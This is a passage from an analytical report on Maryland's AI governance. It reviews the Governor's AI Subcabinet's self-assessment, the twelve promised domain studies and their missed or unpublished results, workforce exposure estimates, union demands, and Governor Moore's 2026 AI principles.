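DoIT's policy is stricter for new systems, requiring an assessment before deployment, so the later deadline matters more. An old statistical model that helps decide benefit claims could run until mid-2027 without an impact assessment, unless the agency modifies it and sends it through intake. Old systems like this have had the most time to affect people, and many predate the rules that would have made an agency examine them.

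### The Subcabinet's verdict on itself

The Act requires the Subcabinet to oversee the inventory, the monitoring of high-risk AI and agencies' compliance. It also required the Subcabinet to report by 1 December 2025 on whether it was sufficient to meet the state's goals for AI, and whether it should become a department or an independent unit. The report, a two-page letter from the Maryland Department of Information Technology titled *Sufficiency of the Governor’s Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet and Evaluation of Potential Transition* (2025), came a day late.

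The Subcabinet found its structure "sufficient and effective" and advised against changing it for now. It said this was mainly because the structure had worked well for departments to set agendas, make decisions and develop strategy together, and because DoIT, as chair and administrator, gave the Subcabinet access to its technology, security and privacy officials and its purchasing authority. For 2026, the Subcabinet planned to use more working groups and bring in more outside experts.

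The argument about shared staff is reasonable, since a new department would have to duplicate much of that expertise. But it leaves out the main advantage of an independent unit, which is that it could check DoIT's own work. Katie Savage, who signed the letter, both chaired the Subcabinet and ran DoIT. Legislators created this conflict of interest in the Act by asking the Subcabinet to judge itself. Still, the letter offers little evidence for its conclusion. It does not mention the inventory, which was due the day before, or give the number of AI proposals that DoIT had reviewed, changed or refused.

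## What were the twelve studies meant to find out, and what came of them?

The order named three critical domains for study, and the Governance Act's longer list brought the total to twelve. The Maryland Governor's AI Subcabinet gave each one a plan, one or more lead agencies and a list of participants. Results were due by December 2025.

The dates below come from the PDF of the memo. The web version, State of Maryland's *Maryland's AI Strategy*, has several incorrect dates. For example, it puts the infrastructure guidelines in March 2025 instead of September.

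| Domain | Main question | Lead | Promised output and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Which jobs and skills will AI change, and what training will people need? | Labor, with Budget and Management (state staff) and the Higher Education Commission (everyone else) | Skills analysis, June 2025; recommendations, December 2025 |
| Critical infrastructure | How should operators of energy, water and food systems manage the risks of AI? | Governor's Office of Homeland Security | Resource library, June 2025; guidelines, September 2025 |
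| Local school systems | How should schools use AI, and what guidance do they lack? | State Department of Education | Teaching guidelines, fall 2025; recommendations, December 2025 |
| Healthcare and human services | Where can AI improve services without exposing sensitive data? | Health; Human Services | Guidelines, March 2025; findings and recommendations, December 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | What new risks does AI bring, and how can it help to find weaknesses? | DoIT's security office | Risk framework, list of promising uses and pilots, December 2025 |
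| Economic development | How can AI help to create jobs and businesses? | Commerce | Economic impact report and recommendations, December 2025 |
| Data privacy | Which state data may train AI, and with what protection? | DoIT's privacy, security and data offices | Rules on acceptable use, June 2025; risk register, October 2025; recommendations and training, December 2025 |
| Criminal justice | Should the justice system use AI, where, and with what safeguards? | Judicial Information Systems | No dated output; work "throughout 2025" |
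| Public safety | Should police and emergency services use AI, where, and with what safeguards? | State Police; Governor's Office of Homeland Security | No dated output; work "throughout 2025" |
| Licensed occupations | Should AI skills count towards a licence, and how should boards supervise its use? | Labor; Health | Survey, June 2025; recommendations, December 2025 |
| Elections | How can AI help to run elections, and how can the state counter misinformation? | State Board of Elections | Data from the misinformation reporting portal, July 2025; analysis, December 2025 |
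| Procurement | How should the state buy AI, keep competition open and spread contracts fairly? | General Services; DoIT | No dated output; work "throughout the year" |

The studies on criminal justice, public safety and procurement had only the general December deadline. That deadline was loose because the Subcabinet allowed a study to result in a report, a pilot, a policy change or an "agency workstream", depending partly on resources. An agency could have satisfied the plan by starting a workstream, without publishing anything.

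The memo doesn't include the ranking that the Act required. It comes closest when it calls schools "one of the state's most pressing domains", because students and teachers already use AI widely. Labor shared the lead on both workforce studies and on licensed occupations, and DoIT led or shared the lead on three domains. Most of the final results were due in the same month, so a ranking would have helped an agency that fell behind decide what to finish first.

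### Jobs inside and outside government

The workforce plan contains two studies. In the first, Labor and the Department of Budget and Management would work out which state jobs need which AI skills and find training to match. They would also identify areas where the state should limit or avoid using AI. One model for how to recruit specialists was the AI Corps, a team of AI experts at the federal Department of Homeland Security.

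The Subcabinet's stated goal for state employees was to use AI in ways that "enhance, rather than replace, human workers". The memo has no test for whether an agency is meeting this goal. It is unclear, for example, whether an agency would meet it if it automated part of its claims work and then reduced its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, without dismissing anyone.

The second study covered the rest of Maryland's workforce. The Department of Labor and the Higher Education Commission would identify the occupations at greatest risk over the next three to five years, and those where workers would need new skills. They would take that analysis to unions, colleges and groups representing underserved communities, then make recommendations. This order was sensible, since a union can say more about a list of affected occupations than about AI in general, but a late analysis would delay both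 the consultations and the recommendations.

### Infrastructure guidelines built on a federal framework

The infrastructure study started from the federal framework that Moore's advisory board had helped to shape. The Governor's Office of Homeland Security was to adapt the framework to Maryland's energy systems, waterways and farms. The Subcabinet saw opportunities for AI in infrastructure but also new openings for attackers. For instance, if a water utility let AI adjust its treatment process, someone might do damage by feeding the system false sensor readings, without taking over the controls.

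The office would first identify the actions Maryland should take and consider setting up a state advisory council on AI in infrastructure. A library of resources for operators would come next, followed by the guidelines. The plan is slightly inconsistent, because the timeline includes guidelines even though the office also had to decide whether the sectors needed state guidance at all.

On 9 December 2025, the office and four other state bodies briefed Senator Hester's joint committee on cyber threats to infrastructure. The committee's account of the meeting, in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Summary Reports of Committees To the Legislative Policy Committee* (2026), covers attacks on power, water and telecommunications, and how agencies would respond. It does not mention the AI guidelines, which were due that September. The omission is only weak evidence that the office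 had not written them, since the account is short and the meeting was about cyberattacks in general.

### Courts and police

The Act's wording for criminal justice and public safety is almost the same, covering whether and how the state should use AI, in what contexts and with what safeguards. The Subcabinet wrote that the history of racial and economic disparities in criminal justice "demands a rigorous approach", and that evaluators should check both whether a system is accurate and whether it would entrench those disparities.

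The tasks are much milder than the introduction. The courts would form a subcommittee to write guidance on AI, ask people where AI could improve court services, and build prototypes that automate clerks' work or answer the public's questions. Only the guidance could deal with the hardest questions, such as whether a judge should see a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Prisons, prosecutors and public defenders were to take part, but no task specifically covers their work.

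The choice of lead may explain the missing dates. Judicial Information Systems is the technology office of the courts, which are a separate branch of government, so the Subcabinet could not impose a timetable on them.

For public safety, the leads would ask state police forces how they use or might use AI, and collect ideas for low-risk pilots. They would also set up a task force to help investigate crimes committed with AI. The most useful task was to add risks specific to law enforcement to DoIT's intake process, because that would affect every later request from the police.

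The participants in the public safety study are police, transport and security bodies, plus DoIT. They include no civil liberties groups, defence lawyers or community organisations, although the Subcabinet named civil liberties and community trust among its concerns. By contrast, the study of state employees includes unions and the Civil Rights Commission. The Subcabinet promised to list police AI systems and their risk in the public inventory, but the inventory includes neither for the State Police.

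### Which state data may train AI?

The Act's privacy item is specifically about the ability to train AI systems, which raises a different problem from ordinary use. A caseworker who asks an AI tool to summarise a file exposes that file once, but a model trained on thousands of files may later reproduce their details for other users. Removing one person's data from a trained model is also difficult.

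DoIT's first task was to write a policy, based on the state's existing data levels, on when agencies may use confidential state data to train AI. The Responsible AI Policy came out shortly before the June 2025 deadline, but its high-risk rule for such data does not by itself settle whether a vendor may train its model on that data.

The next task was to compile a risk register, a list of what could go wrong at each stage of an AI project, with a remedy and timetable for each risk. DoIT would also invite vendors to demonstrate technologies that protect privacy. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out much about any one person. Another is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

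These tools would protect against different risks. Homomorphic encryption can hide records from the company that processes them, but the results may still reveal something about a person once the agency decrypts them. Differential privacy limits what the results reveal but makes them somewhat less accurate. DoIT would therefore have to choose a tool for each use, and it could use the register to see where the risks are.

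### Reports that the public has not seen

In February 2026, two months after the deadline, Bell and colleagues told senators that the agencies had "crafted" reports and recommendations. They said these would inform strategy for 2026 and that there would be "more soon". They gave the workforce study as their example.

But in the same presentation, Labor listed its workforce impact analysis, meetings with interested groups, and surveys of licensed occupations as "ongoing". Under the roadmap, the analysis was due in June 2025 and the survey results in September. Labor may have drafted a report while still working on the evidence, but the slides include no explanation.

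They do include one early finding. Labor analyzed job postings and concluded that opportunity in Maryland now "looks more like a diamond", with fewer openings at entry level. The slide has no figures or dates and does not separate the effect of AI from other reasons employers might hire fewer beginners.

Bell and colleagues gave no findings for the ten domains other than workforce and licensed occupations. Neither their slides nor the state's strategy page contains the health and infrastructure guidelines, the privacy risk register or the economic impact report. Some of these may exist unpublished, because the Subcabinet promised to share results with the governor and the legislature but did not explicitly promise to publish them. Unpublished recommendations are of no use to residents, or to the local school systems and private utilities that were among the intended users.

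The legislature's second source of advice on AI also stalled. In 2025 lawmakers created a workgroup to study many of the same subjects, including privacy, jobs and government use of AI, as well as AI in private business. According to the University of Maryland Center for Cyber, Health, and Hazard Strategies' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Implementation Workgroup Annual Report* (2026), the group held no meetings and made no recommendations in its first year because the Senate president and the House speaker had not appointed its leaders. Meanwhile, the center's staff prepared bylaws, a list of policy topics and a database of AI bills from every state.

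### Two estimates of how many workers AI could affect

The main workforce figure in the February presentation came from a 2024 US Treasury report, not from Maryland's studies. The report put 29.5 percent of Maryland's workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, second only to the District of Columbia at 39.8 percent. AI could "augment", automate or reshape a large share of the tasks in these jobs, so the figure includes people whom AI might make more productive as well as people it might replace.

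The governor's innovation team produced a higher estimate, with 39.6 percent of Maryland's workforce in occupations at high risk of automation, the largest share of any state, according to WBFF (2026), a Baltimore television station. The team used 2023 federal data on occupations and had large language models rate whether AI could perform each task. It called the work a "preliminary investigation" that does not represent the administration's position.

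Risk of automation should be a narrower category than exposure, which also covers jobs that AI would only assist. Yet its figure is higher, which suggests that both figures depend heavily on the method and on where the researchers drew the line for "high". Neither figure forecasts job losses, since cost, law, customers' preferences or the tasks that remain may lead an employer to keep a worker whose tasks AI can do. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, because two different methods put Maryland first among the states.

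The state's training programmes are small by comparison. In July 2026 it awarded $1.23 million to organisations that expect to train nearly 600 people, or about $2,000 per person, in fields such as life sciences and manufacturing. That September, nine months after the recommendations were due, WBFF asked Moore what the plan was for workers who lose their jobs to AI. He spoke of "guardrails" and community involvement, but did not name a framework for protecting displaced workers or a level of job losses at which the state would step in.

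### A say or a veto for workers

Unions want more than the roadmap offers. In a statement filed with the slides of Bell and colleagues, Donna Edwards of the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, agreed with the state that AI should augment workers, not replace them. But the federation also wants employers to negotiate with unions over how they use AI, what data it collects and how it affects duties, performance reviews and staffing. The Subcabinet had promised only to meet labour leaders and "incorporate worker perspectives".

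An agency can hear an objection in a meeting and go ahead anyway, whereas bargaining could require it to agree on terms first. The federation also wants employers to show that AI will improve working conditions. DoIT asks agencies for a tool's expected benefits during its intake process, but those could just be lower costs.

Negotiating over every tool would slow the introduction of ones such as meeting transcription. Delay is a weaker objection to bargaining over tools that score employees' performance or reduce the number of staff an agency needs, which are the federation's main concerns. Agreements on those uses would also make the "enhance, rather than replace" goal somewhat easier to enforce, since a union could object when an agency automated work and left the posts empty.

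### A new adviser, but no visible new strategy

In August 2026, Maryland's strategy page still had the 2025 text, including the promise of results by December 2025. The state may have a newer strategy that it has not posted there. The closest thing to one in the February presentation is a single slide of aims, such as spreading expertise across agencies, deepening training and managing tools centrally. It describes 2026 and beyond as the period of "enterprise adoption".

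Moore also set three broad goals for AI: economic development, a stronger workforce and better state services. By June 2026, he had chosen Michael Boyce to pursue them as Senior Advisor for Responsible AI, succeeding Nishant Shah. Boyce had founded and led the AI Corps, the federal team of 50 senior experts that the memo recommended as a hiring model. He had also written federal policy on generative AI at the White House budget office.

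Boyce's duties include coordinating the Subcabinet, arranging partnerships and updating the state's governing documents, according to the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Announces Senior AI Advisor for State of Maryland*. Those duties would put Boyce in a good position to publish the studies or turn them into a strategy, but the announcement mentions neither task.

### From using AI to regulating it

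On 22 September 2026, Moore announced principles for developing, deploying and regulating AI that reached well beyond state government and centred on communities, workers and children. "Marylanders deserve guardrails that safeguard their rights, privacy, and dignity," he said (Wood, 2026, *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate*). The next day, he proposed rules for data centers but not the pause that some opponents wanted (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

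The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (2026) opens by citing the lack of federal guardrails, rather than any finding from the twelve studies, as the reason for acting. It is unclear whether the detailed principles draw on the studies. They would have been only a partial guide, because most of them concern how the state itself uses AI or prepares for its effects. Those on jobs, privacy and infrastructure would have been the most relevant.

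Moore gave a similar reason on 1 October for forming a bipartisan group of governors with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana. He said that without federal leadership, governors "cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). The group worked through the National Governors Association, which Moore chaired that year.

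The group published its own principles on 22 November. The governors want the federal government to handle national and international risks, and states to keep the power to protect residents and govern how people and organisations use AI. They also want help for workers facing disruption. Announcing the principles in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), Moore said workers should "have a voice in deployment of new technology". This is closer to the Subcabinet's consultation than to the unions' bargaining.

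Another principle is that safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, with regular reviews as the technology changes. Maryland's studies could have supplied some of that evidence, but *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) does not mention the studies in its summary of the principles.
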